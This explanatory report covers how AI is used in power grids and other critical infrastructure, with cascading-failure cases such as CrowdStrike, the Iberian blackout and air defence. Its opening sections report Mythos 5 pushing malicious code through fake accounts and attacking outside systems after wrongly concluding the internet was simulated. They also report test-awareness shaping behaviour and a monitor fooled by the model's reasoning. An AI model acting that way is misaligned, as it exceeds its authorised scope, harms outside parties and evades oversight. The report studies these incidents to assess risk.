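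Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has some direct evidence for training. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded it only for accepting failure. It released a version without this training, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers that decision a mistake.

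In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 on a wider range of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both models started from the same copy, so the comparison is good evidence that the training changed the scores. It is weaker evidence that the model would behave better in real use, because its score might also have improved if it had only become better at recognising tests.

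Recognising a test can bias a model's results in either direction. A model that detects an alignment test may behave unusually well, while one that detects a fake network may attack it because nobody would get hurt. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, which is sensible because Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that the real internet was simulated.

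More simulated tests are unlikely to settle the dispute by themselves, because monitored use can reveal behaviour they miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, showed its most concerning behaviour only after a 24-hour alignment review, when Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring.

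### Anthropic's risk rating

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain, according to the documentation for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the full argument. Its first threat model is misalignment in high-stakes settings. The report covers both known misalignment and misalignment that Anthropic's tests may have missed, including kinds that appear only in certain situations.

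Anthropic distinguishes catastrophes that could arise from its own use of its models from those that could arise from others' use, which it considers less likely. Infrastructure operators would fall into the second group, but none of the report's eight main claims about misalignment is specifically about them. A utility therefore learns little about its own exposure from the report's rating. A local blackout could also do serious damage without meeting Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe.

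METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

### What carries over to deployed defenders

A defensive agent that tests a utility's network needs many of the same skills as the models in these incidents, and it can misjudge its surroundings in the same way. Suppose a utility asks an agent to attack a replica of a substation, but an engineer has accidentally left the replica connected to the real one. An agent that reasoned like Mythos 5 might see live breakers responding and conclude that the replica was very realistic. An agent could also mistake one company's substation for another's in a network where dozens of them have similar names and equipment.

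Impossible tasks are also common outside tests. For example, a utility might ask an agent to restore contact with a controller that has physically failed. The incidents suggest that a persistent agent may then try routes its operators never considered, especially if it has no accepted way to report failure. Models also crossed boundaries in Anthropic's sandbox tests, which involved ordinary software and data work, so the tendency is not confined to attack exercises.

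There are also good reasons not to expect the same behaviour from a deployed defender. The testers had told the models to break into something, which makes attacking a new system a smaller step than it would be for an agent asked to read logs. Some of OpenAI's agents could also work on a problem for far longer than its products allow. The usual safeguards were off, too. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that using the software and instructions from its products could reduce its agents' tendency to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold.

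How much these safeguards would help a utility depends on the agent's task. A utility that wanted an agent to test its defences would probably need to relax Anthropic's filters, because they flag so much legitimate cyber work. It could keep the filters on for an agent that only sorts alerts.

Automated monitoring has a similar weakness. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them.

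These incidents can't be used to estimate how often a deployed defender would fail. Anthropic's first review found harm in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in about one in five of its runs at AISI. The tests used different models and tasks. AISI had also given every agent internet access, while Anthropic was searching for runs in which a model might have reached the internet by accident. A utility that deliberately connects an agent to its equipment is closer to AISI's situation, even if its agent has a safer task and better safeguards.

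## What does AI do in running power grids?

Automatic equipment has helped run power grids for about a century, and most of it involves no AI. A grid can therefore depend completely on automation but very little on AI. In control rooms that have adopted AI, it mostly makes predictions and gives advice, while people or conventional controllers still take the actions.

### How a grid stays stable

Power lines store almost no electricity, so generators and batteries have to supply what customers are using at every moment. If demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 cycles a second in Europe or 60 in North America. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

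Some of these problems leave no time for a person to respond. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes how RTE, the French transmission operator, divides the work by speed. Protective relays in substations act within milliseconds, and controllers that each cover a small area act within seconds. Operators in the control room, who can see the whole network and the forecasts, work over minutes to days.

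A simple relay measures the current in a line and opens a breaker if the current stays above a set value for too long. Engineers calculate the settings in advance and can test the relay by feeding it a simulated fault. Power stations have governors, which let in more steam or water when the frequency drops. If the frequency keeps dropping, other relays disconnect some customers to keep the power on for everyone else. Engineers sometimes choose bad settings, but they can read the rule each device follows and work out what it will do.

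RTE's NAZA controllers automate part of grid operation without machine learning. Each manages about ten substations in an area where wind and solar farms might overload the lines. In a method called model predictive control, the controller uses equations describing the network to predict the effect of each available action, such as reducing a wind farm's output. It takes the best action, measures the result and repeats the calculation. No operator approves each step, but engineers wrote the equations and the limits. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead, so engineers cannot work out in the same way what it will do when conditions differ from those examples.

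AI can have five levels of authority in a grid:

1. forecasting supply and demand
2. finding weak points and intruders
3. advising operators
4. proposing particular switching actions, such as opening a breaker
5. acting without approval

### Forecasting

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses an AI tool called Quartz Solar in its control room. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* explains that the tool uses satellite images and weather data to predict solar output up to 36 hours ahead and updates the forecast every minute. Operators use the forecast to decide how much spare generating capacity to keep ready.

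Open Climate Fix, a non-profit, estimates in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* that its AI solar forecasting tool saves £30 million a year and has halved large forecasting errors. Much of the saving comes from keeping less capacity in reserve, so the operators now rely on the forecast being right. If it overestimated solar output by 1,000 megawatts, they would have to replace the equivalent of a large power station's output at short notice. They could go back to older forecasts and pay for more reserve, so ending this kind of dependence would be expensive but not dangerous.

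ERCOT, which manages about 90 percent of Texas's electricity demand, uses machine learning to forecast how much charge batteries hold and how much power large, flexible customers will use. It averages the forecasts of several models and adds a separate one for some extreme weather. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists advising operators in emergencies as only a possible future use. It attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining how a model reached its answer.

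### Finding weak points and intruders

US Energy Department officials say AI is helping them find vulnerabilities in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). These dependencies can be circular. For example, a gas-fired power station needs a pipeline, and some pipelines need electricity to pump the gas. An AI that maps these links adds little exposure, as does one that only reads code. But if it missed a link, planners might wrongly believe a hospital's power supply was safe. Anyone who stole the map would also learn where an attack would do the most harm.

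The department also runs a research programme called AI-FORTS. The US Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* lists the programme's three aims: to defend the energy system against attackers who use AI, to use AI in that defence, and to protect the AI itself. One of its projects, C2E2, uses large language models to help utilities see when and where an attack is happening. The US Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) reports that C2E2 detects and locates threats with 95 percent accuracy and cuts the time to prepare a utility's data from two months to a few hours.

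The department gives no separate rate for false alarms, which matters because real attacks are rare. If a detector checked a grid once an hour and was wrong 5 percent of the time, it would raise about 440 false alarms a year, and operators might soon start to ignore it. An automatic response would be worse, because the grid would react more than once a day to an attack that wasn't happening. Sandia National Laboratories, which is developing C2E2, will next study how to prevent the model from making up information, known as hallucination.

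Saman Zonouz of Georgia Tech leads DerGuard, a project whose name refers to distributed energy resources (DERs), such as solar panels and home batteries. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that his laboratory has recently looked for security flaws in solar inverters, which connect panels to the grid, and combined AI with knowledge of how power systems operate to detect attacks in near real time. That knowledge helps because a malicious command can look normal to ordinary security software. For example, an order to open a breaker on one of a hospital's two power lines is routine unless the other line is already out of service.

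### Advising operators

The California Independent System Operator (ISO) has gone further than ERCOT in using AI. It coordinates reliability across much of the western United States and receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service every day, plus 200 for transmission equipment. Approving the wrong combination could leave an area short of power. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that a group of AI agents now checks more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night. The agents flag anomalies and show their evidence, and human reviewers make the decision. Khuhro works for OATI, the company that built the system, and reports how fast it is but not how many dangerous requests it misses.

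The reviewers together spend about 40 hours on each day's outages, which is less than five minutes per request. With so little time, they may examine the requests the AI has flagged closely and approve the others with little checking. Human approval then protects the grid against mistaken warnings, but much less against problems the AI misses. During the pilot, the California ISO tested the agents one at a time because they can hallucinate, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Reviewers could check for missed problems by examining a random sample of unflagged requests without seeing the AI's report.

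AI that gives advice during live operation is at an earlier stage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, has built an assistant that answers questions about alarms. In a March webinar, EPRI (2026) showed a new version that also suggests basic actions. It keeps the grid's data separate from the language model, and EPRI says this design eliminates hallucinations. The separation may stop the model from inventing a voltage reading, but it could still misinterpret a correct one.

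### Proposing and taking actions

Operators can often relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect at a substation, which redistributes power among the available routes. This costs much less than paying one power station to produce more and another to produce less. But the number of options grows very quickly. There are 32,509 ways to switch off three lines in a 59-line network, and each needs a calculation to show whether it would overload something else.

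The documented tools for this are still being researched or developed. Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024) describes one the company was developing for TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, to plan the next day's connections. Planning a day ahead would give operators hours to check a proposal. Jendrian (2026) presented a faster tool, in which AI agents proposed switching actions immediately after a fault on a standard test network. An operator with only a minute to approve such a proposal would have to trust most of the calculation behind it.

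The AI at NESO, ERCOT and the California ISO does not act on its own. *Market Insight*, from the industry research firm Verdantix, also finds that utilities make only limited use of AI for autonomous real-time control. Such control may be more common outside the control room. University of Arkansas' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026) describes AI as already helping to detect faults and make "split-second decisions" on the grid. Companies that manage customers' batteries and solar panels also use AI to help control the flow of power, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025).

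### Learning to Run a Power Network

RTE started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network to test whether AI could operate a whole grid. Most entrants used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. An agent learning this way on a real grid could cause blackouts, so the organisers built a simulator called Grid2Op (*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, 2020).

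The first competition, in 2019, used a small network with 20 lines and five generators. Agents had to run it for several simulated days, making a decision every five minutes. They scored zero if the network failed and otherwise earned points for keeping the lines lightly loaded. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that reinforcement learning produced the best results. The organisers moved to a network with 59 lines and 22 generators in 2020, and *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) calls the results encouraging.

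In these competitions, an agent could change the connections cheaply or change the generators' output at a higher cost. The simulator then calculated the new power flow. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) notes that agents could see the network's complete state at every step. Control-room operators often can't, because sensors fail and some equipment has no sensors. They also have to consider things a simulator may leave out, such as a breaker that sticks or a repair crew working on a line that the agent would switch on.

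A European project called AI4REALNET has continued this research with more realistic tests for power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that the project created 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures, along with programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks. One agent that learned by imitating good decisions did better than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. This is promising for routine operation, where good decisions are plentiful, but an agent that learns by imitation has much less to copy in an emergency that nobody has handled before.

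The AI4REALNET project's aims range from full human control to full control by trustworthy AI, but its current tools advise people. AI4REALNET (2026) argues that operators need this help because conventional software can be too slow to find the best switching action in real time. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) described research on real-time control by learning agents as still at an early stage. AI has improved greatly since then, but a better model does not by itself supply missing sensor readings or show how a learning agent would behave on a real grid.

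### What AI could improve

Faster recovery from blackouts may be AI's most valuable benefit. Operators restart a grid in sections and have to match each group of reconnected customers to the power available. Certrec, a company that advises utilities on regulation, reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory say AI could help decide where to send power, which parts of the grid to isolate and which generators to use. The researchers were predicting what their tools could do and did not describe a blackout that the tools had shortened.

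The case for using AI to coordinate small generators is stronger, because no control room could direct 100,000 home batteries by hand. Johns Hopkins APL, a US research laboratory, adds that spreading generation over many sites makes it harder for attackers to cause a blackout. This advantage shrinks if one company controls all the batteries. At five kilowatts each, 100,000 batteries can supply 500 megawatts, as much as a power station, and a single bad command could switch them all off at once. Buterin's objection to central control therefore applies even though the batteries are in thousands of separate homes.

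AI that spots attacks would help small utilities most. In March 2026, an Energy Department official told Semafor that some military bases get their power from small rural utilities with only one person working on IT. That person cannot watch the network all night. That person also has little time to investigate false alarms, so a detector that suits a large utility with a security team might overwhelm a small one.

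### Rare events, false data and lost practice

Severe emergencies are rare, so an AI has few to train on. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that when an AI meets conditions unlike its training data, it may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Developers can simulate more emergencies, but only ones they have thought of. Normal conditions also change as people install batteries and solar panels, which is why ERCOT expects to keep adjusting its models.

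An attacker can also mislead an AI without breaking into it. If false sensor readings made an overloaded line look lightly loaded, the AI might recommend sending more power through it. Control-room software already compares readings with one another and with the physics of the network, so a single false value usually stands out, but several that agree with one another are much harder to notice. Zonouz's laboratory has shown in several studies that manipulated data can fool AI systems, and he argues that a grid should be able to keep operating safely when its AI fails. The US Department of Energy says it has funded a platform called Mjölnir, on which utilities can test their own models against such attacks.

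People could correct many of these errors, but only if they still know how to run the grid themselves. An operator who approves an AI's proposals every day gets less practice at finding solutions. The AI is most likely to fail in an unusual emergency, when the operator would need that skill most. This concern rests more on reasoning than on measurements from control rooms, and today's tools leave operators with most of their work. AI might also help with training, since EPRI's assistant has a mode that gives novices fuller explanations. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend investing in simulator training and exercises. Some of those exercises should take place with the AI switched off, so that operators practise working without it.

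### How much grids depend on AI today

Transmission grids depend on AI much more for efficiency than for stability. If NESO, ERCOT and the California ISO switched off their AI tools tomorrow, they would probably face higher costs, poorer forecasts and longer hours for reviewers, but the power would stay on. Without their protective relays, by contrast, the next serious fault could destroy equipment and black out a region. The role of AI is less clear for home batteries and solar panels, because companies outside the utilities control them.

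Grid operators' dependence on AI is likely to grow. Under its *Volta programme*, NESO plans to use machine learning to improve both its forecasts and its decisions about which generators and batteries to run. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. A utility could check its dependence by running the control room without AI for one day each year. If operators could no longer do that safely, the AI would have become essential to the grid, even if a person still approved every action.

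## Can one defensive error spread through tightly connected systems?

The harm from a defensive mistake depends partly on what else the failing system can disturb. The best-known theory of how small faults grow into large accidents predates modern AI and came from the study of nuclear plants and other risky technologies.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are interactively complex, which means that separate failures can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. They are also tightly coupled, which means that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene.

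Either property alone is manageable. A large office has many odd interactions, but its staff usually have days to sort them out. A conveyor belt stops all at once, but the cause is easy to see. When a system has both properties, its operators have to act within seconds on a problem they do not yet understand. Perrow therefore wrote of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019). He called such accidents normal because the system makes them inescapable, even if they are rare.

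Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can fail or interact with the others. Suppose a plant installs a second pump and a sensor that switches between the two. A faulty sensor could turn off a healthy pump. If both pumps use the same power cable, cutting it disables both. Managers may also run the plant harder because they trust the backup.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took the more hopeful view that good organisation can make up for a dangerous design. They based this on studying organisations that run hazardous systems with very few disasters, such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. They attributed these safety records to constant training, backup staff and equipment, and a habit of treating small mistakes as warnings.

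The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No accidental nuclear war has happened, which seems to favour the Berkeley researchers. But Sagan found what his publisher, Princeton University Press, calls a hidden history of "close calls" in formerly classified archives. He thought these fitted Perrow's theory better, because something other than the safeguards had often prevented disaster. Near misses are ambiguous evidence, though, because each one shows both that a safeguard failed and that something else stopped the accident.

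Another criticism of Perrow matters more for defensive AI. *Beyond Normal Accidents* accepts that backups add complexity and encourage risk-taking, but objects that he considered no other engineering remedy, such as removing a hazard or simplifying a design. Hardening often does this, since repairing a flaw adds no new part. A standing defensive agent is an extra part with its own connections, so Perrow's warning applies to it much more directly. Sharma and Pursiainen consider AI in infrastructure vulnerable to normal accidents for this reason, and say a failure is most likely to spread to other services through electricity and communications.

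### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company's security software, Falcon, includes a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can watch every program and block malicious ones. It also loads early when a computer starts, so it is running before most malware. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files of rules for spotting new kinds of attack, so the company doesn't have to release a new driver each time.

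CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash through five steps:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange messages. Each rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied values for only 20.
2. Tests missed the mismatch because the test rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read it. The first rules that customers received were written the same way and worked.
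3. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released new rules "as part of regular operations", in the words of CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). One of them required a particular value in the 21st field.
4. An automated checker approved the rules, because it also assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values.
5. On customers' computers, the driver looked for the missing value, read past the end of the list and hit an invalid memory address. In an ordinary program, this error would normally close only that program. In the kernel, it stopped the whole machine.

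CrowdStrike did not release the rules in stages. A staged release could have confined the crash to a small first group. It took ten days for the number of online Windows machines running Falcon to return to about 99 percent of its usual level.

Engineers wrote the faulty rules, so this was not an AI failure. Falcon does use AI to detect threats, but CrowdStrike describes the rules as "separate and distinct" from its AI. The outage also didn't require an attacker or any unusual event. Falcon is useful because it has deep access, runs on most of a customer's machines and receives new rules quickly. Those same features allowed one bad file to stop millions of computers in a morning.

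A company that supplied one AI agent to hundreds of utilities would be in much the same position as CrowdStrike, and its errors could be harder to find. A crash is obvious immediately, but an agent that began misjudging one rare command after a model update might work normally for months, until many utilities needed that command on the same day. CrowdStrike's engineers could also find their mistake by counting fields, but nobody can inspect an AI model that way.

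The outage only partly supports Perrow's argument. No single fault was enough to cause it. The mismatch did no harm until a rule used the 21st field, and even then a check on the length of the list would have caught the error. One of the safeguards, the automated checker, gave false reassurance. But CrowdStrike needed only a simple fix, the missing length check, which it added six days later. Nothing about the system had prevented it from doing so in February, so the crash looks more like an avoidable mistake than an inevitable accident.

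### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The blackout is relevant to defensive AI because devices meant to protect equipment spread the failure. The official investigation, by a panel of 49 experts, describes relays, power plants and manual switches rather than AI, and the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025) found no sign of a cyberattack.

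Grid operators have to control voltage as well as frequency. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the lines and the equipment connected to them without doing useful work. A power plant can hold down the voltage around it by absorbing reactive power, so if that plant disconnects, the voltage rises.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission operators, describes how the failure spread. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later it lost another 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and almost immediately afterwards 928 megawatts across five provinces. Each loss removed some of the plants that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:19, Spain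 and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of the European grid. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the transformer disconnected, the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

Each relay was protecting its own equipment, but sources disagree about whether they all acted correctly. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, gives the voltage on the main-grid side of the Granada transformer as 417.9 kilovolts, which was within limits. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) calls the disconnections that triggered the blackout incorrect. Red Eléctrica runs the Spanish grid, so it has an interest in blaming the power plants. The Spanish government's committee offers a possible explanation that is more favorable to the plants. If voltage on the main grid rises quickly, the voltage on the other side of a transformer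 can become too high before the transformer adjusts. A relay there would be right to act, even though readings on the main grid looked normal.

ENTSO-E's panel found that many of the settings either did not meet the official requirements or met them but did not suit the needs of the wider grid. A relay with the second kind of setting could work perfectly and still make the blackout worse. Nobody can say how many relays had each kind, because some plant owners had no fault records. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not determine why those plants had disconnected.

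Load shedding, in which relays disconnect some customers when frequency falls, also worked as designed. But the main problem that day was high voltage, which load shedding can worsen because lightly loaded lines push voltage up. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) makes this point about load-shedding schemes in general. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies, paid for the review, but ENTSO-E's panel also concluded that the defence plans could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

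Human operators did no better than the machines. Earlier that half-hour, they had calmed two sets of power swings, but their measures also raised the voltage. Equipment called shunt reactors could have lowered it again, but only about 58 percent of its capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time. The panel recommends automating this step, so in one respect the Spanish grid had too little automation.

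Three weeks later, high voltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia. ENTSO-E (2026) reports that every transformer linking the country's 400-kilovolt and 110-kilovolt networks disconnected. Having several transformers usually protects a country against losing one, but it helps little when the same condition makes them all disconnect.

### Data centres that left the grid together

On the evening of 10 July 2024, two protective systems in Virginia, each sensible on its own, combined to turn a fault on one power line into a much larger disturbance. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes the event in its *Incident Review*.

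A device that protects a power line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Relays cut the power to the line within milliseconds. They then tried to reconnect it, as designed, because many faults are brief and clear on their own, but this one was permanent. The relays made three attempts from each end of the line, two of them simultaneous, so the area had six faults in 82 seconds. Each caused a voltage dip that lasted less than a tenth of a second.

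Many nearby data centres protect themselves by counting voltage dips and switching to backup power after three within a minute. They then stay off the grid until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared at once. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, and most of it did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection attempts and the data centres' counting rule, so a data centre that tested only its own backup system would have found nothing wrong.

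The grid's frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 cycles a second, and operators brought the voltage back to normal. But losing customers raises voltage, as losing the Spanish plants did, so a larger loss can cause further losses. This happened in Virginia on 22 July 2026. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected after a routine fault, and the resulting high voltage made another 1,099 megawatts disconnect. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, and the second loss did not cause a third.

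Data centres have little reason to stay on grid power during a voltage dip, because switching to batteries costs the owner almost nothing, while a computer failure is very expensive. The grid operator has to deal with the consequences of the switch. Power Magazine reports that companies copied the same reference designs across campuses, so their sites disconnect together. US regulators have ordered binding standards for such customers, but PJM does not expect rules on staying connected through brief disturbances until 2027. A utility that bought a defensive AI would have a similar incentive to make it cautious with the utility's own equipment, even if that meant disconnecting a plant its neighbours needed.

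### Fifty utilities and one model

A hypothetical example shows how sharing a model changes the risk. Suppose fifty utilities each use a defensive AI and each have a 1 percent chance per year of a serious defensive error. The errors could be independent, or all fifty utilities could use the same model, with a single flaw causing all the errors.

| In a given year | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
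|---|---|---|
| Expected number of utilities that fail | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 39.5% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.015% | 1% |
| Chance that all fifty fail | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1% |

If each of fifty utilities has a 1 percent chance of failure every year, the expected number of failures is the same whether they share a model or have independent errors. Sharing a model makes a year with no failures much more likely, but it also creates a 1 percent chance each year that all fifty fail, which is practically impossible with independent errors. An individual utility could not detect the difference from its own record, because its own risk is the same in both cases.

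The two cases would be equally bad if fifty failures at once did exactly fifty times as much harm as one. They would probably do more, because after a single failure, neighbouring utilities can lend crews, spare parts and power. Suppose one failure costs $10 million, but a failure of all fifty costs $5 billion, ten times as much as fifty separate ones. The expected loss is then about $5 million a year with independent errors and $50 million with the shared flaw. The shared model would be no worse only if its chance of error were ten times lower, at 0.1 percent.

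A single model shared by all fifty utilities might be more reliable, because one supplier with fifty customers can afford more testing than fifty small suppliers, and a single fix would protect everyone. Splitting the utilities among five models would reduce the chance that all fifty fail to one in ten billion, but it would raise the chance that at least one group of ten fails to about 5 percent. A country that could cope with ten failures but not fifty should choose the split.

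These figures hold only if different models fail independently, which may not be true. Models from four developers attacked outside systems during tests in 2026, so buying from several companies does not guarantee different mistakes. But a shared flaw causes simultaneous failures only if something triggers it everywhere at once. CrowdStrike's update reached its customers at the same time, and the voltage dips in Virginia reached all the nearby data centres. With AI, a model update could be the trigger, or an attacker could find an input that confuses the model and send it to every utility.

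### When automatic isolation stops a cascade

Fast disconnection also protected people during the Iberian blackout. As Spanish plants shut down, France at first supplied more power, and net flows into Spain peaked at about 3,800 megawatts. Once the two grids fell out of step, the flow reversed, and at one point Spain was sending out almost 5,600 megawatts while short of power itself. Relays then cut the connection in the few seconds available, which no control room could have done. The Government of Spain found that the links to France had worked as designed. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance apart from brief effects in a small part of southern France, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

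Sharma and Pursiainen consider this kind of task suitable for full automation, with no person approving or supervising each action, because people are too slow to stop an electrical cascade. Their condition is that the system's design and safeguards ensure that it works safely. The Spanish load-shedding equipment met its requirements but still failed, because its designers had prepared mainly for low frequency. Safeguards therefore have to suit the disturbance that actually happens, even if nobody has seen it before.

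Isolating part of a system can stop a cascade or feed it, depending largely on what that part was doing. The relays in Virginia disconnected a faulty line, which was the source of the trouble, while those in Spain disconnected plants that were helping to hold the voltage down. For isolation to work, the rest of the grid must also be able to manage without the missing part. Grid operators normally plan to survive the loss of any single large element, a rule known as N-1. Red Eléctrica says the events of 28 April went far beyond what this rule covers.

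A defensive AI could face the same limit. Isolating an infected office computer removes a threat and causes little disruption. Disconnecting a 500-megawatt power station may also be sensible if an intruder has reached its controls, and a grid with 1,000 megawatts in reserve would survive. But if five such stations used the same AI and it detected the same intruder, or the same false alarm, at all of them, the grid would lose 2,500 megawatts within seconds. Each disconnection might look correct to that station's owner. An attacker who knew how the AI reacted could cause the shutdowns by convincingly imitating an attack, without breaking into the controls.

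Stix and colleagues advise operators to assess how failures could cascade between AI and other systems before deploying AI in a high-stakes setting. The Virginia case suggests that this assessment must cover several organisations at once, since neither the utility nor the data centres could have found the problem by testing only their own equipment. The AI would also need some delay or margin before acting so that a brief disturbance could pass, but too long a delay would let a real intruder do damage.

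An AI with data from the whole grid might avoid some of these mistakes, because it could calculate how a disconnection would affect other areas. But if one system had both that data and the authority to act on it, a single flaw could again affect every utility. Separate local devices with different settings are less likely to fail together, but each has to act without information about what the others are about to do.

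## What does automated air defence show about human supervision?

Armed forces automated air defence decades before modern AI existed, because missiles leave a crew very little time to respond. Suppose a missile flies at one kilometre a second and a ship's radar first detects it 30 kilometres away. The crew has 30 seconds to identify it, decide whether to fire, and destroy it. An interceptor of the same speed takes ten seconds to fly ten kilometres, so to hit the missile at that distance from the ship, it must launch while the missile is still 20 kilometres away. That leaves the crew ten seconds to identify the missile and decide. If the interceptor misses, a second one launched immediately would meet the missile only five kilometres from the ship.

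This is much harder with several missiles. A person who needs five seconds to approve each shot could approve two in those ten seconds, so in an attack by ten missiles, eight would get closer before anyone had approved a response to them. Aircraft are slower, which gives people more time to identify them. An airliner climbing at 380 knots takes about two and a half minutes to cover 30 kilometres.

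### Who approves a shot

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the US Army handled this trade-off. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it (a human "on the loop").

Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had little chance of hitting anything friendly there, and in a nuclear war its users would have accepted the risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, so when the Army introduced it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley thinks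 the Army was too confident in the mode after the war.

Other systems divide the work differently. Aegis runs the air defences of US cruisers and destroyers, Phalanx is a gun that protects a ship at very short range, and Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets.

| System | What the equipment can do by itself | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Classifies objects and, in automatic mode, fires at them | Approves each shot or, in automatic mode, can halt one |
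| Aegis | Tracks many objects and, in its most automatic setting, fires at those that match preset rules | Sets the rules, chooses the mode, approves or stops shots |
| Phalanx | Finds, tracks and fires at fast objects closing on the ship | Turns automatic firing on or off |
| Iron Dome | Predicts where rockets will land and picks out those that threaten people | Approves launches |

According to public descriptions, these systems make their main decisions using rules that engineers wrote, not machine learning. Patriot's computer, for example, checks an object's flight path against a list of criteria. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. After an accident, investigators can read the criteria and identify which one was wrong, which they could not do with a machine-learning model.

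### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats. Aegis, the cruiser's combat system, fired only after the captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key.

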